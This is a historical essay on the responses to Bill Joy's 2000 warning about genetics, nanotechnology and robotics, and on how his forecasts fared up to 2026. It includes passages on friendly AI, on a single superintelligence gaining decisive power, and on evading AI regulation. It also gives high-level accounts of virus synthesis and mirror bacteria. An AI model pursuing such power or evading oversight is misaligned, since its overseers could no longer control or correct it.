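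The Soviet case also weakens Dyson's view of biologists as restrained. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged his government in the early 1970s to apply the new genetics to weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme went on to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference, whose organisers had left biological warfare off the agenda. The restraint that impressed Dyson was real, but it concerned accidents and came from scientists who could speak freely.

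An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk tested his claim about complaints. It killed at least 66 people in the spring of 1979. The United States asked in 1980 whether a weapons plant was responsible, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Meselson himself found that explanation plausible for years. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and a team led by Meselson then traced the deaths to a plume of spores from a military laboratory. The right to complain had achieved little for twelve years. It became more useful after the defector Vladimir Pasechnik gave Western governments something specific to complain about, which suggests that a treaty needs whistle-blowers or inspectors. In July 2001, six months after the Davos debate, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

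Preventive action has its own risks, as the Iraq war showed. The United States invaded about five weeks after Dyson's essay appeared, partly to remove biological weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

### Milton and the word "thereafter"

Dyson ended by comparing the control of science to the censorship of books. In 1643 the English Parliament ordered that no book could appear without a licence, and John Milton attacked the order the next year in *Areopagitica*. (Dyson wrote that England had just emerged from its civil war, but the war was still going on, which makes Milton's position bolder.) Dyson thought the fear of corrupting books had been as reasonable as the modern fear of germs, because religious doctrines had helped to cause terrible wars and nobody could take a book back once it was published. He proposed reading Milton with the word "experiment" in place of "book".

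Milton agreed that the state should keep a "vigilant eye" on books and "thereafter" punish those that did harm. Dyson considered "thereafter" the important word because it meant the authorities could act against a book only after it had done harm, not prevent its publication. Milton also argued that good and evil come from the same material, so a censor who removes one removes the other. Biologists face the same difficulty, since a study of how a virus evades the immune system may help both a vaccine designer and a murderer.

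The comparison fails because the two harms spread differently. A book harms people through its readers, who can reject it, and other writers can answer it, whereas a contagious disease infects people who never chose to be involved in the experiment. Punishing the scientist afterwards cannot undo the deaths. The threat of punishment might still make scientists careful, and Joy's liability proposal relies on this, but Dyson's own reading of *Prey* shows where the threat fails. He described Julia as a capable, well-meaning gambler who could not afford to lose. She was dead by the end of the novel, and a fine would hardly have stopped her anyway, since she already faced the ruin of her company and career.

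The guidelines that Dyson admired also violate Milton's rule, because they forbade some experiments before anyone had tried them. It makes little difference that scientists wrote them, because Milton also objected to licensing that the printers' own guild, the Stationers' Company, helped to enforce, and he accused its members of seeking a monopoly. Dyson could not consistently oppose all prior restraint and praise the biologists' guidelines.

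Milton suggested a compromise that Dyson left out. He approved of an earlier order that required printers to register their names, so that the authorities could find whoever was responsible for a harmful book. A similar rule for biology would let scientists do an experiment without permission if they first declared what it was and who was doing it. Inspectors could then respond faster to an accident, and a laboratory that had declared nothing would already be breaking the law. The rule would do little against a terrorist, but it would burden research less than licensing would.

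Physicists have also tried controlling knowledge, with mixed results. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in the United States not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result with their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, although historians disagree about how much this mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. This episode complicates the contrast that Dyson's letter drew between responsible biologists and irresponsible physicists.

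Kevin Finneran's *Weapons and Hope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2003, was a friendly response to Dyson's essay. Finneran summarised Dyson's advice as going ahead and dealing with dangers when they emerge, because nobody can predict a discovery's risks or benefits early on. He also quoted an older remark of Dyson's, that however crazy an act is, if it is physically possible, one technological society in a million might feel driven to do it. The remark supports Joy's case better than Dyson's, because Joy feared that small groups would soon be able to do what once took a whole society.

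The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) called the essay a libertarian response, using Dyson's own label. But Dyson accepted a treaty against weapons, laws on human experiments and a list of forbidden procedures. He objected to a government telling scientists what they may not learn.

Dyson became more relaxed about biology itself. In his 2007 essay "Our Biotech Future", he looked forward to children designing new creatures as a game. He called the dangers real and serious, but left the questions they raised to later generations. The farmer and essayist Wendell Berry found this irresponsible, and asked why anyone should assume that grandchildren would be clever enough to answer questions that their grandparents were "too dull or lazy to answer". Dyson replied in Berry, Herman and colleagues (2007), *‘Our Biotech Future’*, that people who dislike the new tools have no right to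 impose their tastes on their grandchildren. That is a good argument against permanently banning a useful tool, but it counts equally against releasing an organism that nobody can recall.

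## What the replies showed about divisions among Californian technologists

Freeman Dyson accepted Joy's warning but rejected much of his remedy. Others in Joy's circle saw no danger, or looked forward to the change he feared. The replies suggest that members of the technology industry had never agreed with one another, although Markoff had described Joy in March 2000 as breaking ranks with a customarily optimistic industry. The best single record of their disagreements is the July 2000 issue of *Wired*, which printed letters from 85 readers.

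### What Joy's peers wrote to *Wired*

The Extropian who summarised the letters in *Responses to Joy in Wired* noticed that even well-known advocates of technology often had something good to say about Joy's warning. The science fiction novelist Bruce Sterling was glad that an "ubergeek" had spoken up like a responsible adult, with a moral crisis and a personal confession. Sterling thought the moral crisis should always come first, by which he presumably meant before the disaster.

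Tim O'Reilly, whose company published programming manuals, compared the essay to the farewell speech in which the painter Sir Joshua Reynolds repudiated a lifetime of academic art. Edmund Burke, who was in the audience, said he had heard an angel speak, and O'Reilly wished political leaders would be as moved by Joy's essay. The comparison is slightly generous to Joy, who had not repudiated his own work and stayed at Sun for another three years.

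Joy thought his industry had barely reacted. In *Valley to Bill Joy*, a Wired News report of 5 April, Chaudhry (2000) quotes him as saying there had been no "broad outpouring of concern" within it, and that ordinary people seemed better able to understand the point. In 2001 he was still saying the high-tech world had hardly responded.

This was an exaggeration, because some of the best-known people in computing had answered Joy in published letters. But Joy wanted concern, and many of his peers offered only attention or praise. Sterling and O'Reilly could admire his candour without giving anything up. Jim Clark offered to help but doubted that scientists could halt a line of research.

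Other correspondents took up particular points. George Dyson wrote about ordering a designer organism from suppliers, and Bob Metcalfe about technology's brakes. The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, who reprinted his letter on his own website, objected in *Letters to the Editor* that much advanced research on artificial intelligence did not even tax the computers of 2000, so a million-fold increase in power would not remove the real bottleneck, people's poor understanding of intelligence. Progress since then counts against his argument, because researchers have made machines far more capable largely by using far more computing power, without first working out a theory of intelligence.

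In a message to the Extropians on 14 June, Hal Finney wrote that several letter writers had concentrated on just one of Joy's three technologies, and he thought Joy had made a mistake by lumping them together. With nanotechnology, he mainly feared misuse, because most nanomachines would not copy themselves. With biotechnology, he worried more about accidents, since organisms already copy themselves. With artificial intelligence, he thought the difficulty would be the "subtle challenge" of living among minds more intelligent than human ones.

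Finney's point explains some of the confusion. Gilmore wrote about nanotechnology, Freeman Dyson about biotechnology and Davies about intelligent machines. Davies could be right that intelligent machines were a long way off, and Dyson could also be right that engineered diseases were a serious danger.

### Sorting the replies

Most of the replies can be sorted by their answers to two questions, whether the danger was real and whether anyone should limit research because of it. The table below covers fifteen people who wrote to *Wired* and twenty who answered Joy elsewhere, in articles, at the Stanford symposium or on mailing lists. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, have not appeared before. Yudkowsky, a twenty-one-year-old self-taught in artificial intelligence, wrote in *Re: Bill Joy again*, a February 2001 message to the Extropians' mailing list, that Joy's threats were "more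 or less real" and his remedies unworkable. He wrote that if aliens landed, Joy would scream and run around in circles, while the Men in Black would ask to see their passports. Atkins, who later founded an institute with Yudkowsky, told the same list in June 2000 that *Wired* and its readers had caught up with where the Extropians had been in about 1995. He wondered whether hastening superhuman intelligence might be an alternative to relinquishment.

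A person counts as believing the danger was real if they accepted that at least one of the technologies could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Limits include laws, bans on particular designs, and rules that scientists write for themselves.

| Answers | Letters to *Wired* | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real, limit some research | Freeman Dyson, Gold, Kurzweil, Smarr, Vinge (5) | Drexler, Freitas, Koza, Merkle (4) | 9 |
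| Danger real, no limits | Jim Clark, Gilmore (2) | Brian Atkins, Finney, More, Yudkowsky (4) | 6 |
| Danger doubtful, no limits | Kelly, Metcalfe (2) | Brown, Dertouzos, Duguid, Gilder, Vigilante (5) | 7 |
| Danger doubtful, limit some research | None | None | 0 |
| Transformation of humanity acceptable, no limits | Samantha Atkins, Stock (2) | Moravec (1) | 3 |
| No clear answer to at least one question | Davies, George Dyson, O'Reilly, Sterling (4) | Brand, Hillis, Holland, Lanier, Myhrvold, Reddy (6) | 10 |
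| Total | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Fifteen of the 25 people who gave clear answers thought the danger was real, so Joy's critics did not generally deny it. Those fifteen disagreed about what to do. Nine would accept some limit on research, and six would not.

Several placements are debatable. Freeman Dyson and Larry Smarr wanted scientists to restrain themselves, as the gene splicers did in the 1970s, so they would move down a row if only compulsory limits counted. By 2010 Kelly had accepted much of Joy's account of self-replication, which would move him from the third row to the second.

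Merkle is the hardest to classify. He told Chaudhry that relinquishment was "not possible and foolish", because other countries might develop the technology. Yet he helped to draft the Foresight guidelines, which ruled out replicators that could survive in nature. He opposed giving up nanotechnology but favoured giving up one kind of machine, so whether he supported relinquishment depends on how broadly the word is defined. The same is true of Kurzweil. None of the 35 endorsed Joy's whole programme, though Rich Gold came fairly close.

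We cannot tell from these numbers what technologists in general believed. *Wired*'s editors chose which letters to print and shortened at least some of them, cutting the part of Peter Trei's in which he took Joy seriously. The table covers only fifteen of the 85 correspondents, and many of those fifteen were famous. Five of them accepted limits and six opposed them, so if one opponent had changed sides, supporters of limits would have outnumbered opponents. An Extropian who was disappointed by the 85 letters said most were favourable to Joy, so the table probably makes him look more isolated than he was.

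### Inevitability, liberty and staying human

Joy was more troubled by people who accepted his forecast and did nothing than by people who disputed it. He told Chaudhry that scientists had become fatalistic, as if "it's all going to happen anyway". Moravec showed this attitude when he told her that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable", because they were merely components in an evolutionary process bigger than themselves. Joy replied that people did not have to subject their moral choices to Darwinism.

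Merkle also thought that nobody could stop the technologies, but his reason was rivalry between countries, whereas Moravec's was evolution. Governments can sometimes reduce rivalry by treaty, which they cannot do with evolution. Rivalry also gives countries a reason to build only some technologies. Two countries might race to build a nanotechnology that makes cheap goods or precise weapons, but neither gains anything by being first to build a machine that would destroy its own farmland. Merkle's argument, unlike Moravec's, therefore leaves room for the narrow ban on free-living replicators that Merkle favoured.

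Brown and Duguid thought that Joy's forecast ignored society, but they agreed with him that people can decide what becomes of a technology. In their chapter of *The Invisible Future*, they wrote that Joy was clearly no Luddite and grouped him with Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear energy. On the Extropians' list, by contrast, John Clark had responded to the essay under the heading "Luddites are everywhere!" The division over whether people can choose what becomes of technology was therefore not the same as the division over relinquishment.

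The argument about liberty divided people along more familiar political lines. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) described the Extropians as a California-centred group of "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to develop every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments in the process. For people with such views, an international inspectorate was worse than most of the accidents it might prevent. Gold worked at the Xerox centre in Palo Alto, among Silicon Valley's libertarian engineers, yet he wanted strict controls.

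The government already funded many laboratories, though the libertarians usually pictured it as an outsider forcing its way in. In January 2000, two months before Joy's essay, President Clinton had proposed nearly doubling federal spending on nanotechnology, to about half a billion dollars. A government that funds research can restrict it without searches, by declining to fund a dangerous project or by attaching safety rules to the grant, as the National Institutes of Health had done with gene splicing. This would not stop a privately funded company or a foreign army, but it would apply to a large share of the scientists who could be the first to build a replicator.

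Stock, Samantha Atkins and Moravec disagreed with Joy about which futures people should try to prevent, a question that no inspection, experiment or better forecast could settle. If the solar system in 2100 contained ten billion contented minds, all descended from human beings but none with a human body, Moravec would call that a success and Joy would probably call it extinction. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact about such a future.

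But this quarrel was only about machines and the remaking of human beings. A plague that killed everyone would leave no descendants of any kind, so Moravec had as much reason as Joy to prevent one. Both sides could have worked together on diseases while still arguing about robots. Joy made this harder to see by treating genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem, as Finney had complained.

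### Money and unreliable machines

The theologian Jennifer Cobb, who had worked in the computer industry for twenty years, gave Chaudhry a less philosophical explanation for Silicon Valley's indifference. She thought people there were mainly trying to take companies public as fast as possible. Academic scientists did consider wider ethical questions, but for the first time companies were doing the most advanced research, and doing it for profit. The *Wired* writer Erik Davis saw an emotional stake as well as a financial one. He described people in the Valley as having an intense, giddy attachment to technology, while the wider public felt things were getting out of control.

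The timing supports Cobb. The Nasdaq index, which tracks many technology companies, peaked on 10 March 2000, and the first newspaper report of Joy's essay appeared two days later. A great deal of money in the industry then depended on confidence in the future. Merkle, by then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, told Chaudhry that the existing market structure had worked pretty well and that it would be premature to abandon it.

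But financial interest does not predict people's answers very well. Joy himself had become rich from computers. Freitas also worked for Zyvex, yet he called for a moratorium on experiments with free-living replicators, and Merkle helped write safety rules. Gilmore and More opposed controls for reasons unrelated to share prices. Cobb's explanation better fits the many executives who said nothing. A chief executive who was about to sell shares had good reason to avoid discussing whether the company's products might cause human extinction, and did not need to win the argument.

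Engineers who doubted what machines could do disagreed with investors as well as with Joy. Lanier thought software was too brittle for a robot takeover, and a customer might doubt a salesman's promises for the same reason. Davies's complaint about poor understanding also applied to companies that promised intelligent products. These doubts may explain why some working programmers found both Joy's fears and the industry's hopes overblown. They also explain why such people seldom proposed safeguards, since few expected machines capable enough to need them.

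### Four accounts of the culture

The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had described this culture before Joy wrote, in "The Californian Ideology" (1995). They argued that writers around *Wired* combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with a faith in free markets. In their account, these writers believed that information technology would inevitably empower individuals and make governments less relevant, and forgot how much public money had gone into the computer industry.

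Gilmore's letter fits this description closely. So does the history of Joy's own work, because the Pentagon's research agency had paid for much of the development of Berkeley Unix. But Barbrook and Cameron's account gives no reason to expect that *Wired* would put Joy on its cover or print mostly favourable letters about him. Either the ideology had weakened since 1995, or it had always been more common among the magazine's writers than among its readers. The letters are not enough to show which explanation is right, because editors chose them and there is no comparable set from 1995.

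In his 2006 history of Brand's network, Fred Turner separates the political radicals of the 1960s from the people who founded communes, who distrusted politics and hoped to change society through better tools and a new consciousness. Brand's catalogue served the communes. This helps explain why Brand answered his worries about speed with a clock and a library, and why Kelly proposed reports on the effects of new tools without proposing an authority to act on them. Joy was asking people with this background to return to the kind of politics they distrusted, with treaties and inspectors.

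Turner's history explains less about people whose views came from elsewhere. Kurzweil had built companies in Massachusetts, Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, and Freeman Dyson had learned about arms control in Washington. "Californian" describes a network of magazines, conferences and mailing lists better than where these people lived.

Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2012) focuses on Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies. McCray calls them visioneers because they combined grand visions of the future with detailed engineering and a talent for publicity. They were reacting against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that predicted population and industry would reach the planet's limits. Joy's call to accept limits on technology was therefore one they had been resisting for decades.

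The visioneers and their allies were among the most willing to limit particular designs. Drexler had described gray goo in the same book where he promoted nanotechnology, and Freitas calculated how fast it could spread. McCray's account helps explain this, because someone who has worked out how a machine might operate is well placed to see how it could go wrong. A company selling a finished product has less reason to publish such an analysis.

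The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are much more hostile. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), they argue that a group of movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and, later, effective altruism, grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence. They place people who promise a machine utopia and people who warn of machine extinction in the same tradition.

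The mailing lists of 2000 are good evidence of an overlap in people. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins both wrote to the Extropians' list, and Goertzel, who described the Extropians that September, became director of research at Yudkowsky and Atkins's institute in 2007. The lists are weaker evidence of a shared outlook. The Extropians disagreed about whether the replacement of humanity would be a disaster, and people outside the movement, such as Gold and O'Reilly, also took Joy's warning seriously. The quarrel over relinquishment also provides little evidence about eugenics, because the critics mostly argued about weapons, accidents and surveillance, and seldom about which people should be born.

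### Safe goals for machines

Hardly anyone in these exchanges discussed how to give machines more capable than people goals that were safe for people, though somebody would have to work that out if such machines were going to be built. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the problem in 1960, when he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But almost nobody who replied to Joy in 2000 proposed research on how to meet Good's condition.

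Most of the writers had a reason for not discussing how to make intelligent machines safe for people. Davies and Holland thought that such machines were too far off. Moravec did not mind what the machines would want. The libertarians concentrated on arguing against government controls, and Joy thought the machines should not exist at all. Kelly did mention training machines to be good citizens, and More wanted measures against an unfriendly machine, but neither described how engineers would do this. In a Slashdot discussion of the essay in March, one reader's first thought was that Isaac Asimov had dealt with the idea years before. Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people, but many of his stories are about how those laws go wrong, so they are more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it.

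Yudkowsky did come to treat it as a research problem, but at first he ignored it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000, was his plan to create a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. Like Joy, he thought that nanotechnology might wipe out the human race, so he wanted to build the AI before that could happen, by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005.

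In the plan, he also hoped for rich believers in Silicon Valley, programmers who would work on the project without pay, and no interference from politicians. He wrote that his supporters should oppose or evade any government attempt to regulate artificial intelligence, and that inconvenient laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. He had also made the usual argument about nanotechnology, that slowing it down would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex.

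The plan depended on the machine turning out well. Suppose nanotechnology had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone by 2020, and a superintelligent machine built in 2010 would remove that danger. Winning the race would cut the risk from 30 percent to nothing if the machine were certain to be kind, but would raise it to 40 percent if the machine itself had a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky could leave out the second possibility because he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it.

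He later described how he came to doubt this, in an essay called *That Tiny Note of Discord*. His reasoning in 2000 went roughly as follows:

1. If anything is truly right, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it, so nobody has grounds to object to building one.
2. But perhaps nothing is truly right, and life has no meaning. A superintelligence would then have no reason to respect people's wishes.
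3. Some people would still prefer not to die, even in a meaningless universe. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work.
4. These people would have a reason to oppose the project unless the machine had a fallback morality that protected them.
5. Somebody therefore had to work out how to build such a morality into a program.

Yudkowsky considered this a small fix to an otherwise perfect theory. But the fifth step made him think about morality in the detail a programmer needs to write it down, and he came to see that his original belief was wrong. He reached the subject in an unusual way, starting from a wish to be fair to his funder rather than from Joy's fear of hostile or indifferent robots or from a laboratory accident.

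Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's name from 2013. The institute began in the Atlanta area and did not move to California until 2005. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

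The founders do not seem to have been responding specifically to Joy, because Yudkowsky's plan for such an institute was older than Joy's essay. But they moved in the same circles as he did. In May, Yudkowsky had rushed out a new version of his technical proposals in time for the Foresight gathering where Joy suggested improvements to the nanotechnology guidelines. Brian Atkins wondered about speeding up superhuman intelligence instead of relinquishment, and six weeks later he founded an organisation to do it.

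Few people took up the idea of research on friendly machines at first. In a mailing-list exchange that October, the Australian writer Damien Broderick predicted that mainstream researchers would find it premature, like fitting a horse and buggy with a windshield that could withstand the sound barrier, though he did not share this view. Yudkowsky replied that it would be time to worry on the day somebody built a self-improving horse and buggy. Self-improvement matters because carriage makers had decades to notice that vehicles were getting faster, while a program that improves itself might leave its designers very little time to correct it after the first sign of trouble. In 2000, however, nobody could show that a program would improve itself that quickly.

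In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky treated benevolence as a matter of design. He described the features a machine would need to be benevolent and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. Eugene Leitl, another member of the mailing lists, had raised a serious objection in April, after an earlier version appeared. He argued that machines that were powerful, had agendas of their own and were subject to evolution would be dangerous whatever their goals.

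Leitl had a point, because a well-designed machine might have to compete with others built less carefully. If a carefully built machine doubles its resources every two years and a carelessly built one doubles them every year, then from an equal start the second will have 32 times as much after ten years. Safe goals in one machine are therefore not enough if anyone can build another without them. Joy's critics had raised the same difficulty against relinquishment, that a rule protects people only if everyone observes it. One possible solution was Yudkowsky's original plan, in which the first machine would become powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. But that would give a single program, and whoever had designed it, more power than any inspectorate Joy had proposed.

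By the spring of 2001 the Singularity Institute was asking for donations. Yudkowsky wrote on the Foresight Institute's website, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that it was beginning to "evangelize" friendly AI to other projects. In a second retrospective essay, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that he should have stopped and rethought everything after admitting that artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Instead he went over the standard arguments against relinquishment again, kept believing that openness was good and secrecy bad, and, although his goal had changed, still wanted to start writing code as soon as there was money. He still thought the technology optimists were mostly right about the harm regulation does. But he had grown more sympathetic to what their opponents said about them, and had come to think many of his own hopes for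 science and private industry were just as mistaken.

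## How the warning and the replies have fared, 2001 to 2026

Joy changed his mind less than Yudkowsky did. He kept speaking about the dangers, including at Stanford in 2001, and people continued to answer him. That August the Foresight Institute pointed its readers to new commentaries on Kurzweil's website. In late 2003, shortly after leaving Sun, Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay and that very few of the criticisms had been well considered.

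By then he had written two versions of a book on the subject. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second set out remedies, but they did not satisfy him, and he held it back because "You don't get two shots at something like this." His critics had called relinquishment vague in 2000, and after three years of work he did not think he had solved that problem.

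### A fund for pandemics

According to DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?*, Joy was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins from 2005 to 2014 and concentrated on green technology. In February 2006 the firm raised a $200 million fund for companies working against epidemics. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) called it the first American fund dedicated to biodefence and preventing pandemics. Institutional Investor's *Pandemic fund a natural for Kleiner* traced the fund to years of warnings by Joy and his partner John Doerr. It also reported doubts about whether the fund would make money, because Kleiner's great successes had come from very young companies and this fund would back more mature ones.

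In 2000 Joy wrote that nobody could build defences against engineered diseases in time. Six years later his firm was funding antivirals, faster diagnosis and vaccines that could be made quickly, much as Kurzweil had urged. Joy still wanted limits on knowledge, and in *How much do we need to know?* (Huang 2006) he called the publication of pathogens' gene sequences "really quite dangerous". But his forecast was much milder than in the essay. When Huang asked whether humanity would survive the next hundred years, Joy said he did not expect extinction, though people "could make a pretty big mess".

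Joy also told Huang that insurance might replace some regulation. Companies would bring drugs to market based on actuaries' estimates of the risk, and would withdraw the most dangerous products because they cost too much to insure. Joy described this as less regulation and more accountability, which sounds closer to Postrel's position than to his own call for international inspections. It could work for a drug's side effects, because trials produce data on them, but actuaries have no data on engineered pandemics.

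Covid-19 tested the fund's investments. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) reported that one of its companies, BioCryst, was trying an antiviral on patients and another, Novavax, was developing a vaccine. BioCryst's drug did not help. Novavax's vaccine worked, but American regulators authorised it only in July 2022, nineteen months after the first Covid vaccines. Kleiner never raised a second pandemic fund. The fund's partners may have done more good by lobbying. One of them, Beth Seidenberg, went to Washington once or twice a month to press for a federal agency that would develop vaccines and diagnostics. Congress created the agency in 2006, and in 2020 the agency gave Moderna $483 million for a Covid vaccine.

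The pandemic also showed a drawback of restricting gene sequences. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, Moderna had a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Keeping the genome secret would have delayed the vaccine and protected nobody, because the virus was already spreading. The 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Joy and Kurzweil had wanted kept private, was different because it no longer existed outside laboratories.

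Joy seems to have said little in public about the AI systems of the 2020s. Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* reproduces his summary of a talk at Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025. According to the summary, the talk would include some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI computing. The summary does not mention extinction, and the accompanying note lists Joy as an investor in an AI company.

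### Too early to judge in 2008

For its fifteenth anniversary in 2008, *Wired* returned to the essay. Lucas Graves reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not advanced far enough for Joy's scenario to come true. This was correct, but Joy had been writing about 2030, when he expected computers to be a million times as powerful as in 2000. On that schedule, they would be only about 40 times as powerful after eight years, with nearly all the growth still to come.

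Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid technical progress, later picked the essay as the symbolic point when Americans turned from optimism to pessimism about technology. The stock market did start to fall within weeks of the essay's publication. But investors paid for the AI data centres of the 2020s, so they had not given up on technology.

### Nanotechnology: no assembler

Nobody has built a free-living assembler. Joy thought a breakthrough to assemblers was likely by about 2020. Brown and Duguid's forecast, "probably decades away," has proved more accurate. Kurzweil's date was the 2020s, which have three years left.

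The study of molecular self-assembly that Congress ordered in 2003 appeared in 2006. Its National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments. A successor to Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle had worked, sells a machine that removes single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with the tip of a microscope. It can draw lines less than a nanometre wide but cannot build anything resembling itself.

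Freeman Dyson predicted in 2000 that any robot able to reproduce would borrow its design from biology. The closest thing to such a robot so far fits his prediction. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that small clusters of frog cells, swimming in a dish, pushed loose cells into piles that grew into new swimming clusters. The process lasted only a few generations, the scientists had to supply the loose cells, and the clusters would have died outside the dish.

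The Foresight guidelines did not prevent gray goo, because nobody has built a replicator for them to apply to. The lack of replicators does not prove that assemblers are impossible, since few people tried to build one and governments spent most of their nanotechnology budgets on materials, electronics and medicine. If AI speeds up engineering in general, the slow progress of the past twenty-five years is a poor guide to the next ten.

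### Genetics: easier access, few attacks

Joy's forecast about genetics has proved more accurate. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University assembled live poliovirus from mail-order DNA, following a sequence on the Internet. In 2018 Canadian virologists described how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. In an experiment made public in 2024, researchers at MIT tried something close to the mail-order organism that George Dyson had imagined. They sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, each harmless on its own, to 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

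Yet the people who built whole viruses were trained virologists with well-equipped laboratories, so knowledge alone was not enough. Biological attacks have also been rare. The worst in the United States since Joy wrote came in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, the danger came from a laboratory set up to protect against such attacks. Joy had written about lone fanatics and his critics about hidden laboratories, but neither had led readers to expect this.

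AI may reduce the training people need to make biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with only basic technical knowledge to make them. That September, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that an AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that sixteen of about three hundred worked. They had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the AI's training data, a precaution Kurzweil would call fine-grained relinquishment.

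Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses a 2022 forecasting tournament that included specialists in biological risk and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting events. The median specialist gave a 3 percent chance of an engineered pathogen causing a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8 percent. For extinction, the figures were 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Superforecasters earn their records on questions that are settled within a year or two, so we cannot use those records to decide which group to believe about extinction.

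### Scientists policing themselves

Joy and Freeman Dyson had both trusted scientists to restrain themselves, Joy increasingly and Dyson from the start. Self-restraint has had mixed results since then. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. A federal advisory panel asked journals to withhold the details, then reversed itself after the teams revised their papers. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for a year and then resumed them. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist trained partly at American universities, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He went ahead even though leading scientists had declared three years earlier that this would be irresponsible, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

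The clearest success concerns mirror bacteria. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria could not prey on it. It might infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could retrieve it after its release.

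In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the dangers of mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. They wanted funders not to support the work, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because these could make long-lasting drugs. One of the 38, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

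This is relinquishment in nearly Joy's own sense. The scientists proposed to stop a line of research before anyone knew how to finish it, because self-replication made it dangerous. The proposal is also fine-grained, as Kurzweil wanted. It came from scientists themselves, although Fukuyama had expected them to resist renouncing science. Their case was unusually easy because no company was selling mirror bacteria and chemists could obtain most of the medical benefits without a living cell.

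Two months later about 300 people met at Asilomar, fifty years after the conference there that ended the moratorium on gene splicing. This time the agenda included biological weapons, AI and synthetic cells. Participants broadly agreed that mirror bacteria should not be made, but agreed much less about research on dangerous natural viruses, which many laboratories already do. They issued appeals, but no agency made these a condition for grants, as the National Institutes of Health had done in 1976 after the first conference.

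### Machine intelligence: close to Joy's date

Joy's forecast of computing power has held up well. A fast personal computer in 2000 could do at most about four billion calculations a second of the kind AI uses. A graphics card released in 2025 could do about 100 trillion, or 25,000 times as many. Joy's forecast implied an increase of about 100,000 times by then, so the hardware was two doublings, or three years, behind.

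In 2000 many people thought that hardware was irrelevant. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, expressed "considerable cynicism" about a robotic world arriving in our lifetimes, if at all. It suggested that the relative failure of artificial intelligence might point to some provable limit, like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. No one has found such a limit. "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

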